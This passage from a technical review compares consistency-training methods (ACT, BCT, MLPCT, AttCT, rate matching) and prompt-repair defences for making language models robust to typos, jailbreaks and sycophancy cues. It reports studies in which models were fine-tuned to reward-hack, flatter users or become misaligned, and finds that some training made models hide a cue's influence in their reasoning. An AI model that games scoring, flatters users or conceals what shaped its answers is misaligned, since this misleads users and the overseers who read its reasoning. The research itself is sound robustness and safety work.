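The evidence for language models is less direct, but they already make this kind of error without alignment training. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 50 programming problems in which a decisive word had been flipped, such as "max" to "min". In 46% of cases, the model's program still passed the tests for the original problem. This fell to 34% when a neutral function name replaced the descriptive one, which suggests that the models were partly recalling a known solution from its name. Training on carelessly built pairs could make such errors more common. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. They checked general knowledge and excessive refusals, which might not reveal a loss of attention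 to detail.

### Why the reference has to stay fixed

Let h(x) be the hidden state of the clean input and h(x′) that of the perturbed input. The simplest alignment loss is the squared distance between them, ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖². Both vectors come from the same network, so training can reduce the distance by moving either one, sometimes without making the model more robust. Halving every hidden state cuts the loss to a quarter. Mapping every input to the same vector makes the loss zero, but the later layers can then no longer distinguish one input from another, a failure called representation collapse. Cosine distance depends only on direction, so halving the hidden states no longer reduces the loss, but collapse still does. A similar problem can occur in a model's answers, where, as *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out, generic text would score as perfectly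 invariant.

A stop-gradient is the simplest guard. Each training step computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. A stop-gradient leaves the clean run out of this computation, so h(x) acts as a constant and the loss can push only h(x′) towards it. Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He demonstrated the effect on image networks in 2020. Their design learned useful features with a stop-gradient, but without one the loss quickly reached its minimum and the features were useless for classifying images.

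The target can still drift, however. If the clean hidden state comes from the weights in training, every update also changes the next reference. A frozen copy of the original model prevents this. Irpan and colleagues' activation consistency training (ACT) takes its reference from the model as it was before training began:

ACT loss = average over layers and matching tokens of ‖h_current(wrapped) − h_initial(clean)‖²

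Agrawal and colleagues obtain a frozen copy without storing a second model by switching the LoRA adapter off for the clean text and on for the perturbed text. Gautam and colleagues do the same and call it self-distillation, in which a model supplies the training targets for an altered version of itself.

Using a frozen copy of the model as the clean reference penalizes collapse. Suppose the hidden states are single numbers and two clean inputs have states 10 and 2. Mapping both perturbed inputs to 6 gives an average squared error of 16, while mapping each to its own reference gives zero. But the loss doesn't constrain what the adapter does to clean text, because the adapter is off whenever the model processes clean text in training. In deployment, the adapter would normally stay on for all inputs, because it isn't known which ones contain errors. Adding some pairs with the same clean text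 on both sides would train the adapter to leave the hidden states of clean inputs unchanged.

Another guard is to keep an ordinary task loss alongside the alignment term. Sun and colleagues used:

total loss = task loss + 0.8 × alignment loss

The alignment term compares the output probabilities under the original and the reworded instruction, not the hidden states. The task loss prevents collapse because a model that treats all inputs alike cannot answer them correctly. But the task loss also requires correct answers to train on, so the method loses the advantage of not needing labels.

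The choice of which weights to train mattered as much as the loss. Sun and colleagues measured the accuracy of the 3-billion-weight Flan-T5 on BIG-bench tasks with instructions it had not seen before. Retraining all its weights with both loss terms lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, and full retraining also lowered accuracy without the alignment term. Freezing the model and using both terms to train only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The soft prompt without the alignment term gained only 0.2 points, so most of the small improvement came from alignment.

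Contrastive learning, the remaining guard, adds negatives, which are inputs whose hidden states should stay apart from the perturbed one. Its general formula is:

loss = −log [ exp(s(p, c)/t) / ( exp(s(p, c)/t) + Σₖ exp(s(p, nₖ)/t) ) ]

Here p is the hidden state of the perturbed input, c is the hidden state of its clean version, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the hidden states of the negatives. The function s is cosine similarity, and the temperature t is a small number that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low only if p is closer to c than to the negatives.

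With a temperature of 0.1 and a single negative, the loss is 0.02 if p has similarity 0.9 to its clean version and 0.5 to the negative. If the model collapses, both similarities are 1 and the loss is 0.69, so collapse no longer minimizes the loss. If the negative is a near copy with the opposite meaning, the similarities might be 0.97 and 0.96. The loss is then 0.64, almost as high as under collapse, so training strongly pushes p and the negative apart.

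Randomly chosen negatives prevent collapse, but they do little against over-invariance, because an unrelated sentence is easy to tell apart. Reducing over-invariance requires hard negatives, such as the order with "not" in it. Contrastive Instruction Tuning, a method for handling reworded instructions, uses a contrastive loss. *Sentence Smith* (2025) offers one way to produce hard negatives automatically. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one element, for instance by negating it, and generates a new sentence from the changed graph. A separate model then checks that the meaning changed as intended. *Sentence Smith* used these sentences to test embedding models, but the same procedure could supply training data, at least in English.

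### One-sided references and averages

A one-sided loss keeps the clean input's hidden state fixed as the target and moves only the perturbed one, while a symmetric loss moves both. For example, if the clean state is 10 and the perturbed state is 4, a one-sided loss moves the 4 towards 10, and a symmetric loss moves both towards 7.

The same averaging can make a model's answers to clean questions worse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of attempts when the question is clean and in 50% when it contains typos. Pulling both rates to their average gives 70% on each. The performance drop rate falls from 0.44 to zero, which looks like perfect robustness, but accuracy on the clean question has fallen by 20 percentage points.

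Averaging is more reasonable when no version is clearly a better reference than the others, as with ten equally natural paraphrases. A majority vote over the answers to them can also set the target. Sun and colleagues had reason to treat the original instruction as the reference, because their models usually did better with wordings seen in training. Without such evidence, choosing a reference means guessing which wording the model handles best.

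### Errors in the reference

The main objection to representation alignment is that the reference comes from the model itself. If the model represents the clean question incorrectly, training teaches it to represent the perturbed one incorrectly in the same way. The problem is serious when the reference represents a complete request, but smaller when the pairs contain only instructions, as some of Agrawal and colleagues' do, because an instruction without an item attached has no answer to get wrong.

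Irpan and colleagues dealt with this by filtering their jailbreak data. They ran the model on each harmful request with and without the jailbreak, and kept only the pairs in which it refused the clean request and answered the jailbroken one. Between 830 and 1,330 examples remained, depending on how readily the model refused before training. The filter ensures that the reference is right and that there is a failure to correct. The method therefore needs some judgement of good behaviour, although it needs no written answers.

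Africa and Mani tested what happens when the model already misbehaves. They took seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion weights and fine-tuned them to show one of four faults:

- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples;
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong arithmetic;
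- reliance on a spurious pattern in restaurant reviews.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. In five of the methods, the model generated its own training answers. The other two were ACT and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt as it gave to the clean one. The table shows the average change in misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, with the share of runs that improved in brackets.

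| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious pattern | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

The results for the first two faults and ACT's effect on sycophancy are statistically clear, but the others could be chance. Africa and Mani explain why sycophancy grew in their experiments when Irpan and colleagues had seen it shrink. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary models, whose responses to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic from the start, and their clean responses often contained the fault, so the reference passed it on.

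The reduction in reward hacking is harder to explain. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle behaviours, which vary from one response to the next, and strengthens coherent ones such as agreeing with the user. They found that the responses of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence of brittleness, because it compares two models rather than one model under two wordings. Further training may also remove some faults by itself. When the researchers trained models on their own unselected responses, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, far less than under ACT.

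For a developer, the starting model may matter most. Averaged over the methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to follow instructions before the researchers added the fault. In the instruction-tuned versions, the change was −0.2 points. All these faults were artificial, and the size of the effects varied widely between runs.

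A model can overgeneralize even from a good reference. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone insisting on a harmful request.

### Matching rates instead of activations

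Some cues can't be removed from a text. A user's political views, for example, may show in the phrasing throughout, so there is no clean version to use as a reference. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't need one. It compares how often a model shows a chosen behaviour across a group of related prompts, and doesn't constrain the rest of the response.

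The method samples many responses to each prompt and marks each with T = 1 if it shows the behaviour, such as choosing the answer that the user suggested, and T = 0 if not. The share of ones is the rate p for that prompt. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, then moves p towards a target rate:

reward = −(p − p_target) × (T − p)

Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue receives a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and one that doesn't receives +0.14. The model then follows the cue less often until the two rates match. The target can be the rate on one reference prompt, or the average or minimum over several. Averaging over the whole group removes the need for a clean version but again risks pulling good behaviour towards bad. The method also includes an optional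 reward for keeping a reference rate near its initial value, which Imran and colleagues did not use in their experiments.

One study trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on questions paired with an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on questions from Humanity's Last Exam with six kinds of cue, including the one used in training. On the trained cue, BCT reduced switching to the suggested answer more than rate matching did. On the five new cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching produced a reliable average reduction with GPT-OSS.

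The methods differed more in whether the models disclosed the cue's influence. When the cue still changed an answer, BCT made the models less likely to mention it. Rate matching mostly preserved these mentions, except for GPT-OSS on the trained cue. This matters to developers who read a model's reasoning to find out what influenced it. Imran and colleagues expect ACT to have the same drawback as BCT, because matching the clean prompt's activations also constrains whether the model mentions the cue, but they did not test this.

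Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it also needed 128 sampled responses to each version of each question, or more than 16,000 in total. Every experiment used the prompt without the cue as its reference, so the method remains untested in the case that motivated it, where no clean version exists.

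## Where and how the distance is measured

After choosing the pairs and the reference, a developer has to decide which tokens to compare, at which layers, and with what distance measure. Agrawal and colleagues reduce each text to one averaged vector at one layer, while Irpan and colleagues compare individual tokens at every layer.

Both teams train only the attention part of each layer. An attention block has several heads. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three weight matrices, the query, key and value projections. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. An output projection turns the heads' averages into an update for the residual stream. The layer's other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, then processes each token's vector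 separately.

### Two complete recipes

For Llama 3 8B, the recipe of Agrawal and colleagues has six steps:

1. Take a clean text i and its perturbed version i′ from the 2,882 pairs in AdvMix.
2. Switch the LoRA adapter off, run the model on i, and record every token's hidden state after layer 16 of 32.
3. Switch the adapter on, run the model on i′, and record the hidden states after the same layer.
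4. Average the hidden states of each text over its tokens (mean pooling). This gives one vector per text, even if typos have changed the token count.
5. Compute the cosine distance between the two averages.
6. Update the adapter, which acts on the query and value projections, to reduce that distance. With four pairs per update and ten passes through the data, this takes about 7,200 updates.

The loss is:

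loss = 1 − (m · m′) / (‖m‖ ‖m′‖)

m = (1/n) Σₜ hₜ(i), with the adapter off

m′ = (1/n′) Σₜ hₜ(i′), with the adapter on

Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t after layer 16, and n and n′ are the token counts of the two texts. The dot product m · m′ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and ‖m‖ is the length of m. The loss is 0 when the averages point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposite. The team took its training settings from earlier work on fine-tuning and used the same ones for its denoising model, so other settings might suit alignment better.

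The ACT recipe of Irpan and colleagues works as follows:

1. Take a clean prompt c and its wrapped version w.
2. Run the original model on c and save the residual stream after every layer.
3. Find the longest sequence of tokens with which both prompts end. If the cue comes before the question, this shared ending contains the whole question.
4. Run the model in training on w. At every layer, compute the squared distance between each token's vector in the shared ending and the saved vector for the same token.
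5. Average these squared distances and multiply the result by 0.0001.
6. Update the weights of the attention blocks. The MLP blocks and the table that turns tokens into vectors stay as they are, which saves memory.

ACT loss = 0.0001 × (1 / (L × |S|)) Σₗ Σₜ ‖ h_θ(w)ₗ,ₜ − sg( h_θ₀(c)ₗ,ₜ ) ‖²

L is the number of layers, and l is one layer. S is the shared ending, |S| is its token count, and t is one of its tokens. The model's current weights are θ, and its weights before training are θ₀. The vector h_θ(w)ₗ,ₜ is the residual stream after layer l at token t of the wrapped prompt w. The stop-gradient sg holds the clean vector constant, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a vector's entries.

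### Matching inside the layers

Gautam and colleagues kept ACT's pairs of clean and wrapped prompts but compared quantities inside each layer. Their MLP consistency training (MLPCT) uses the activations inside the MLP block:

a = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

In this formula, x is the token's vector as it enters the block, W_gate and W_up are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The block then converts a into an update for the residual stream. The loss is the average cosine distance between the clean activations a and the wrapped activations ã:

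MLPCT loss = (1/L) Σₗ [ 1 − (1/n) Σₜ cos(ãₗ,ₜ, aₗ,ₜ) ]

Here n is the number of tokens the two prompts share. The MLP weights stay frozen, so the adapter can reduce the loss only by changing what the attention blocks output.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the attention weights themselves. Let A be the weights that head h at layer l gives to the tokens it draws on when it processes token t of the clean prompt, and let Ã be the corresponding weights for the wrapped prompt. With H heads per layer:

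AttCT loss = (1/L) Σₗ (1/H) Σₕ (1/n) Σₜ JSD(Aₗ,ₕ,ₜ ‖ Ãₗ,ₕ,ₜ)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ/Mⱼ), where M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose an attention head puts 0.8 of its weight on the question and 0.2 on the answer options in the clean prompt. In the wrapped prompt, it puts 0.4 on the question, 0.1 on the options and 0.5 on the user's suggestion. If the suggestion, which is absent from the clean prompt, counts as zero weight there, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22, out of a maximum of 0.69 with natural logarithms. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure, would be infinite in one direction because it divides by the clean weight on the suggestion.

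Gautam and colleagues tried seven losses for attention. Those based on squared differences reached values in the hundreds, while the Jensen–Shannon losses stayed near 0.01 and fell most smoothly. The researchers chose Jensen–Shannon for this stability, but smooth training does not by itself show that a loss makes the model less sycophantic.

The choice of what to match may matter less than these formulas suggest. In Gemma 3 4B, training on any one of the ACT, MLPCT and AttCT losses also reduced the other two. On average, the three methods changed the model's activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output of layer 13 and 0.79 in its MLP output. Ordinary instruction training did not produce this shared direction.

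### Cosine or squared distance

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Their cosine similarity is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96, so their cosine distance is 0.04. Their squared Euclidean distance is (3−4)² + (4−3)² = 2. Doubling the second vector to (8, 6) leaves the cosine distance at 0.04 but raises the squared Euclidean distance to 29.

When two vectors have the same length r, the measures are proportional:

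squared distance = 2r² × cosine distance

In the example, 2 × 25 × 0.04 = 2. Typos come close to this case, since David and colleagues found that a typo turns a hidden state but barely changes its length. For typos, then, the two losses differ mainly in how much each token counts. Under squared distance, a hidden state of length 200 counts 400 times as much as one of length 10 that turns through the same angle, while under cosine distance they count equally.

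The large values also explain the small loss weight. Africa and Mani, who built their own version of ACT, report activations with magnitudes of 100 to more than 300 and use a weight of 0.0001 to prevent numerical overflow. Irpan and colleagues chose the same weight because it worked well across model sizes, and because even small gradients from activations can change a model's behaviour a lot.

The same factor can have different effects in different implementations, because some average the squared distances and others add them up. Irpan and colleagues average over layers and tokens. Africa and Mani use the mean squared error, which normally averages over the entries of each vector as well. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, add up the squared distances over all layers and tokens. For Llama 3 8B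 with six matching tokens, the sum is 192 times the average used by Irpan and colleagues, and the mean squared error is 1/4,096 of that average. The AdamW optimiser, which Irpan and colleagues used, largely cancels the scale of a single loss unless the gradients are extremely small, but the scale matters when a second loss is added. When Irpan and colleagues trained a model on ACT and BCT together, it behaved much like a model trained on BCT alone, and they suspect that ACT's small weight let the BCT loss dominate.

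Two comparisons favour cosine distance, though neither involves typos. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) converts an ordinary language model into a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The conversion keeps the new model's hidden states close to the original's. Using cosine distance instead of squared distance raised the share of HumanEval's 164 programming problems solved at the first attempt from 12% to 18%, a gain of only about ten problems. The paper's explanation is that hidden states vary in length between layers, tokens and stages of training, so scale can dominate a squared distance.

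The other comparison comes from Gautam and colleagues' tests of MLPCT. They trained Gemma 3 4B on 4,000 prompts with misleading suggestions, changing one setting at a time. The scores below are biased reasoning rates, meaning the share of questions on which the model picks the suggested wrong answer when the prompt contains the suggestion, minus the share when the prompt doesn't. The model scored 0.532 before this training.

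| Setting | Choice | Biased reasoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Cosine distance, all layers, equal layer weights, query and value projections | 0.070 |
| Distance | Smooth L1 | 0.094 |
| | Mean squared error | 0.164 |
| | Normalised mean squared error | 0.358 |
| Layers in the loss | Last half | 0.092 |
| | Last quarter | 0.108 |
| Layer weights | Rising linearly with depth | 0.074 |
| | Rising exponentially with depth | 0.072 |
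| Projections trained | Query, key, value | 0.060 |
| | Query, key, value, output | 0.036 |
| Normalisation | On | 0.064 |

Smooth L1 loss squares small differences and grows linearly with large ones. It did better than mean squared error, which fits the idea that a few large entries distort a squared loss.

Normalised mean squared error, which scales the vectors to a standard length before comparing them, did worst by far. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about magnitude, but cosine distance also discards magnitude and did best. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. A likelier cause is that averaging the squared error over thousands of vector entries makes the loss so small that training slows down.

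The last row gives a rough idea of the noise. If normalisation here means scaling every vector to length 1, it cannot change a cosine distance, so the difference between 0.070 and 0.064 would be variation between runs. The differences between the layer weightings are no larger, but mean squared error and training all four projections have much larger effects.

### Which tokens to compare

Mean pooling avoids having to pair tokens between texts of different lengths, but it dilutes local changes. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, all with the clean hidden state (1, 0), and a typo changes only one of these states, to (0, 1). The changed token is at cosine distance 1 from its clean version. The pooled vector is (0.95, 0.05), and its cosine distance from (1, 0) is only about 0.0014. Measuring the distance for each token and then averaging would give 0.05, about 36 times as much.

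When a single token changes, the pooled distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of tokens. In a text of 100 tokens it would be about 0.00005. An unchanged token with a long vector reduces the distance further. In many models the first token's hidden state is far longer than the rest, and if one of the 19 unchanged tokens in the 20-token text had a vector of length 100, the pooled distance would fall to about 0.00004. Errors can also cancel. If one typo moves a token from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and another moves a second token from (1, 0) to (1, −1), the average does not change and the loss is zero.

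The effect is probably milder in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments than in this example, because their texts are short, the attacks often change several words, and a typo also shifts the hidden states of the tokens just after it. Long prompts with a few scattered typos would be harder for the recipe.

A pooled distance is also a poor guide to which model is more fragile. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure, cosine distance between mean-pooled hidden states, to grade-school arithmetic problems with inserted, swapped or mistyped characters. The last-layer distance was 0.066–0.105 for Llama 3 8B and 0.016–0.023 for the smaller Phi-3.5. Yet Llama 3 still solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved without the character errors, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60–72%.

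Comparing tokens one by one requires a rule for pairing them. In early trials, Irpan and colleagues matched activations at all token positions, and training diverged, probably because some positions had no meaningful counterpart. For example, a word in the cue could line up with an unrelated word or with padding. Training became more stable when they matched only the ending that the prompts share.

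Hidden states before a cue are the same in both versions, so the shared ending is also where a cue at the start of a prompt has its effect. If the cue comes at the end, the shared ending can shrink to the few markers that close the user's message. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although ACT still reduced them.

Shah and colleagues deliberately train on such short endings. Their jailbreak prompts reword the whole request, so the clean and wrapped versions share only about six tokens at the end. These are the markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply and, in reasoning models, the first markers of its reasoning. The loss trains the model to reach the same state on both versions just before it starts to respond. The number of matched tokens doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, and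 the clean vectors need computing only once. But the model can still attend to the rest of the wrapped prompt while it responds, and the loss doesn't match the vectors there.

Shah and colleagues also add a term to protect ordinary behaviour:

total loss = loss on adversarial pairs + λ × loss on harmless pairs

In the harmless pairs, both sides are the same ordinary instruction, and λ sets the weight of these pairs. Agrawal and colleagues' recipe has no such term. Shah and colleagues report that adding it restores some of the general ability that models otherwise lose in training, especially under BCT.

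Gautam and colleagues pair tokens by their character positions in the text that both prompts contain. This also works when the shared text is in the middle of a prompt. With typos, the same rule could pair the words around a misspelling, but the misspelt word would have no exact match. One option would be to pair its last token with the last token of the correct word, since by then the model has processed the whole word in both versions.

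A more flexible rule lets one item match several others in part. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses it to compare the answers that a model writes to a clean and a perturbed prompt, after cutting each answer into segments. The cost of matching segment u of the clean answer with segment v of the perturbed one is:

c(u, v) = 1 − cos(e_u, e′_v)

where e_u and e′_v are vectors that represent the two segments' meanings. An optimisation method called optimal transport then finds the set of partial matches T(u, v) with the lowest total cost. The drift of segment u is d_u = Σᵥ T(u, v) c(u, v), and the loss is:

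loss = (1/U) Σᵤ d_u + (1/β) log Σᵤ exp(β d_u)

U is the number of segments in the clean answer. The first term is the average drift. The second is a smooth version of the maximum, and a larger β brings it closer to the true maximum. The smooth maximum would counter the dilution in the 20-token example, where it is about 1.00 with β = 10, while the average distance is 0.05. The method compares written text, so its usefulness for hidden states is still a guess.

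No pairing rule helps when the clean prompt lacks most of the relevant text. Gautam and colleagues had this problem when they applied activation matching to conversations in which the user keeps rejecting the model's answers. Their clean prompt was only the opening question. Because the question comes first in both versions, matching it alone gives almost no training signal. So they widened the comparison to include the latest answer and rejection, a median of 612 tokens, most of which had no counterpart in the clean prompt. The loss fell smoothly, but the model did not become calmer. They also suspect that matching every entry of the vectors diluted the few directions that represent frustration.

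### Which layers

The choice of which layers' activations enter the loss is separate from the choice of which layers' weights training may change. A loss at layer 16 can only train weights in the first 16 layers, because later layers don't affect the hidden state there. The recipe of Agrawal and colleagues therefore leaves the upper half of Llama 3 8B unchanged.

They chose the middle layer as a compromise. They expected basic features of the text to help correct typos, and contextual meaning, which develops deeper in the network, to help correct word swaps. They report no tests of other layers. For Flan-T5 they used the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. This choice is easier to justify, because the part that writes the answer receives only the final output from the encoder. Llama has no such single channel, and in Irpan and colleagues' patching experiment,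 restoring one layer helped much less than restoring all of them.

For MLPCT, the loss worked best over all layers, as the table above shows. Gautam and colleagues found a different pattern for AttCT:

| Layers in the AttCT loss | Biased reasoning rate, MMLU | Biased reasoning rate, held-out questions | Sycophantic answers, Anthropic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.005 | 0.0231 | 76.6% |
| Last half | 0.010 | 0.0231 | 73.4% |
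| Last quarter | Below 0.001 | 0.0210 | 71.4% |

The untrained model scored 0.517 on MMLU. All three versions nearly eliminated the effect there, so they are hard to rank on that test. The differences are larger on the Anthropic test and favour the last quarter. Gautam and colleagues suggest that late attention patterns matter most because they lead directly to the output. Applying the loss only to late layers can still train the earlier ones, because the late attention patterns depend on what the earlier layers compute.

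Another of their experiments suggests that, after training, activations at a single layer can produce most of the correction. They copied the residual stream at layer 26 of a Gemma 3 4B model trained with ACT into the untrained model on the same prompt. On questions that only the trained model answered correctly, this recovered 78% of the gain. Recovery was strongest at layers 22 to 32 and very small at early layers. Because ACT had trained on every layer, the result doesn't show that a loss at layer 26 alone would have worked as well.

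Irpan and colleagues tested the other decision, which weights to train, by using ACT to update either all layers of Gemma 2 2B or only the later half. They scored each model with the harmonic mean of two percentages, an average that stays close to the lower one.

| Weights updated | Avoids the wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 64.0% | 58.6% | 0.612 |
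| Later half | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.600 |

They conclude that sycophancy doesn't arise only in later layers. The drop in the combined score is small, and the two 95% intervals, 0.604–0.620 and 0.592–0.608, overlap slightly. Within that score, training every layer made the model less sycophantic but somewhat less accurate on clean questions.

Labiosa and colleagues found a similar drawback. They trained small LoRA adapters in different five-layer windows of four models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, using correct answers to perturbed arithmetic problems. Early windows did the most harm and the deepest did the least, but adapting every layer was worse than adapting any single window. On multiple-choice questions the pattern was the same but much weaker. They attribute this to early adapters changing the input to every later layer, even on clean text. They confirmed that an adapter's effect on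 clean hidden states persisted through all the layers above it, and that the total effect was largest for the earliest windows. Because they trained on answers rather than activations, their result is a reason to check clean accuracy but doesn't settle where an alignment adapter should go.

One might instead choose the layer by measurement. Labiosa and colleagues compared two ways to do this, which gave different layers. The first was to find where the clean and perturbed hidden states were furthest apart. In Llama 3 8B the distance grew towards the output, while in Phi-3.5 it was largest in the early layers and then partly shrank. The second was to copy clean activations into the perturbed run one layer at a time, which rescued the most answers at layers 1 to 8 in both models. Across layers, the distance and the share of rescued answers were negatively correlated, at −0.72 to −0.88.

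That correlation comes from only two models, and because neighbouring layers resemble each other, Labiosa and colleagues estimate that there are effectively only three to five independent layers. Part of the pattern in Llama 3 may also come from the experiment's design, because restoring an early layer gives every later layer clean input, while restoring a late layer leaves the perturbation in all the layers before it. Even so, a large distance at a layer is weak evidence that aligning that layer would help most.

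Their study also shows that an apparent gain from a loss on hidden states can disappear when the test is corrected. To keep the adapted model's hidden states close to the frozen model's, they added a loss term equal to one minus the cosine similarity between them. This seemed to improve accuracy by 7.3 points, but the test had cut off the models' step-by-step reasoning too early and counted unfinished answers as empty. When they gave the same trained model enough room to finish, the 7.3-point gain became a 3.5-point drop.

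The best layer may also change during training. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturbed the hidden states of safety-trained models directly and measured how much less likely the original response became. They found that the most vulnerable layer was not a stable property of a model and that it moved after robustness training. Aligning only the weakest layer may therefore leave a new weak point at a layer the loss doesn't cover. Llama 3 8B seems especially exposed if only layer 16 enters the loss, because training doesn't change the layers above it and any remaining difference can grow again on the way to the output.

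Repeating the layer measurements after training would show whether the weak point has moved. Including every layer in the loss, as ACT does, protects better against a moving weak point but constrains the model more. Gu and colleagues disturbed activations and studied safety behaviour, so the weak point may not move in the same way when a model trains on typos. They also found that some inputs were vulnerable at every layer, and for those, adding similar examples to the training pairs would probably help more than choosing a different layer.

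## Comparison with denoising, ensembling and smoothing

Representation alignment changes the model so that it can handle a perturbed prompt. The alternative is to repair the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues tested both approaches under the same conditions and found that repairing the prompt worked better on average, but the margin depends on the kind of perturbation and on how the average is calculated.

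### How the rivals work

Self-denoising uses the model itself to restore the clean text. Agrawal and colleagues prompt the model with a warning that an attack may have altered a sentence, a list of words it must not change, and three perturbed instructions paired with their originals. The model writes a reconstruction, choosing the most probable token at each step, then follows the reconstruction to do the task. The repeated version feeds each reconstruction back through the same prompt until the text stops changing, for at most five rounds. The fine-tuned version trains a LoRA adapter to make the repairs and also repeats the process.

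Instruction ensembling replaces one reconstruction with five and takes a vote:

1. Give the model the denoising request five times, with random sampling switched on so that the rewrites differ.
2. Run the task on each item once under each of the five instructions.
3. Take the majority label. With two possible labels and five votes, there can be no tie.

If each of the five rewrites led to the right answer 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority answer would be right 94% of the time. In practice the errors are correlated, because the rewrites all start from the same damaged instruction and the same misreading can appear in most of them.

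Perplexity smoothing doesn't ask a model what the text should say. Perplexity is a version of negative log-likelihood, so misspellings and odd word choices usually raise it. The method searches for a similar instruction with lower perplexity:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the perplexity changes. Skip common words and the answer labels.
2. Hide the word whose deletion matters most, and have a small model that fills in blanks (DistilRoBERTa) propose five words for the gap.
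3. Score the resulting instructions with GPT-2 and keep the five with the lowest perplexity.
4. Repeat for the next word, up to ten words, and use the best instruction at the end.

Randomised smoothing, a different technique despite its name, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the predictions. This can give a mathematical guarantee but works poorly if the model handles altered text badly. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) addresses that weakness by having the model clean the altered copies before making predictions.

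### The head-to-head experiment

Agrawal and colleagues compared six defences on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They used their three tasks, which cover grammar (CoLA, about 1,000 texts), questions and passages (QNLI, 5,500) and film reviews (SST-2, 1,800). Each task had six instructions, three that stated the task directly and three that gave the model a role, such as a grammar-checking tool. They tested two attacks, TextFooler, which swaps words, and DeepWordBug, which edits characters, for a total of 72 combinations of model, instruction and attack.

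Alignment and fine-tuned denoising both used AdvMix for training. Of its 2,882 pairs, 2,530 come from *Adversarial GLUE* and are ordinary task texts, such as two questions that may or may not be duplicates. The other 352 are attacked instructions from PromptBench, a library for testing prompts. The test uses none of the source datasets, but it does use TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which are among the eleven attacks that produced AdvMix.

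The table gives the performance drop rate (PDR) under each attack. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published PDRs, show how much of the undefended model's PDR each method removed. The last two columns are averages reported in the paper.

| Method | Word swaps | Character edits | Average PDR improvement | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.174 | 0.077 | – | 80.1% |
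| Representation alignment | 0.113 (35%) | 0.053 (31%) | 33.8% | 79.8% |
| Instruction ensembling | 0.130 (25%) | 0.037 (52%) | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, once | 0.130 (25%) | 0.016 (79%) | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.125 (28%) | 0.015 (81%) | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 0.072 (59%) | 0.030 (61%) | 59.2% | 79.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 (−5%) | 0.110 (−43%) | −16.3% | 79.3% |

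Alignment removed more of the damage from word swaps than plain self-denoising did, but far less of the damage from character edits. The published average improvement hides this contrast because it is a ratio of mean PDRs, and word swaps account for 69% of the total PDR without a defence. The mean PDR over the two attacks is (0.113 + 0.053)/2 = 0.083 with alignment and (0.174 + 0.077)/2 = 0.1255 without a defence. This is an improvement of about 34%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

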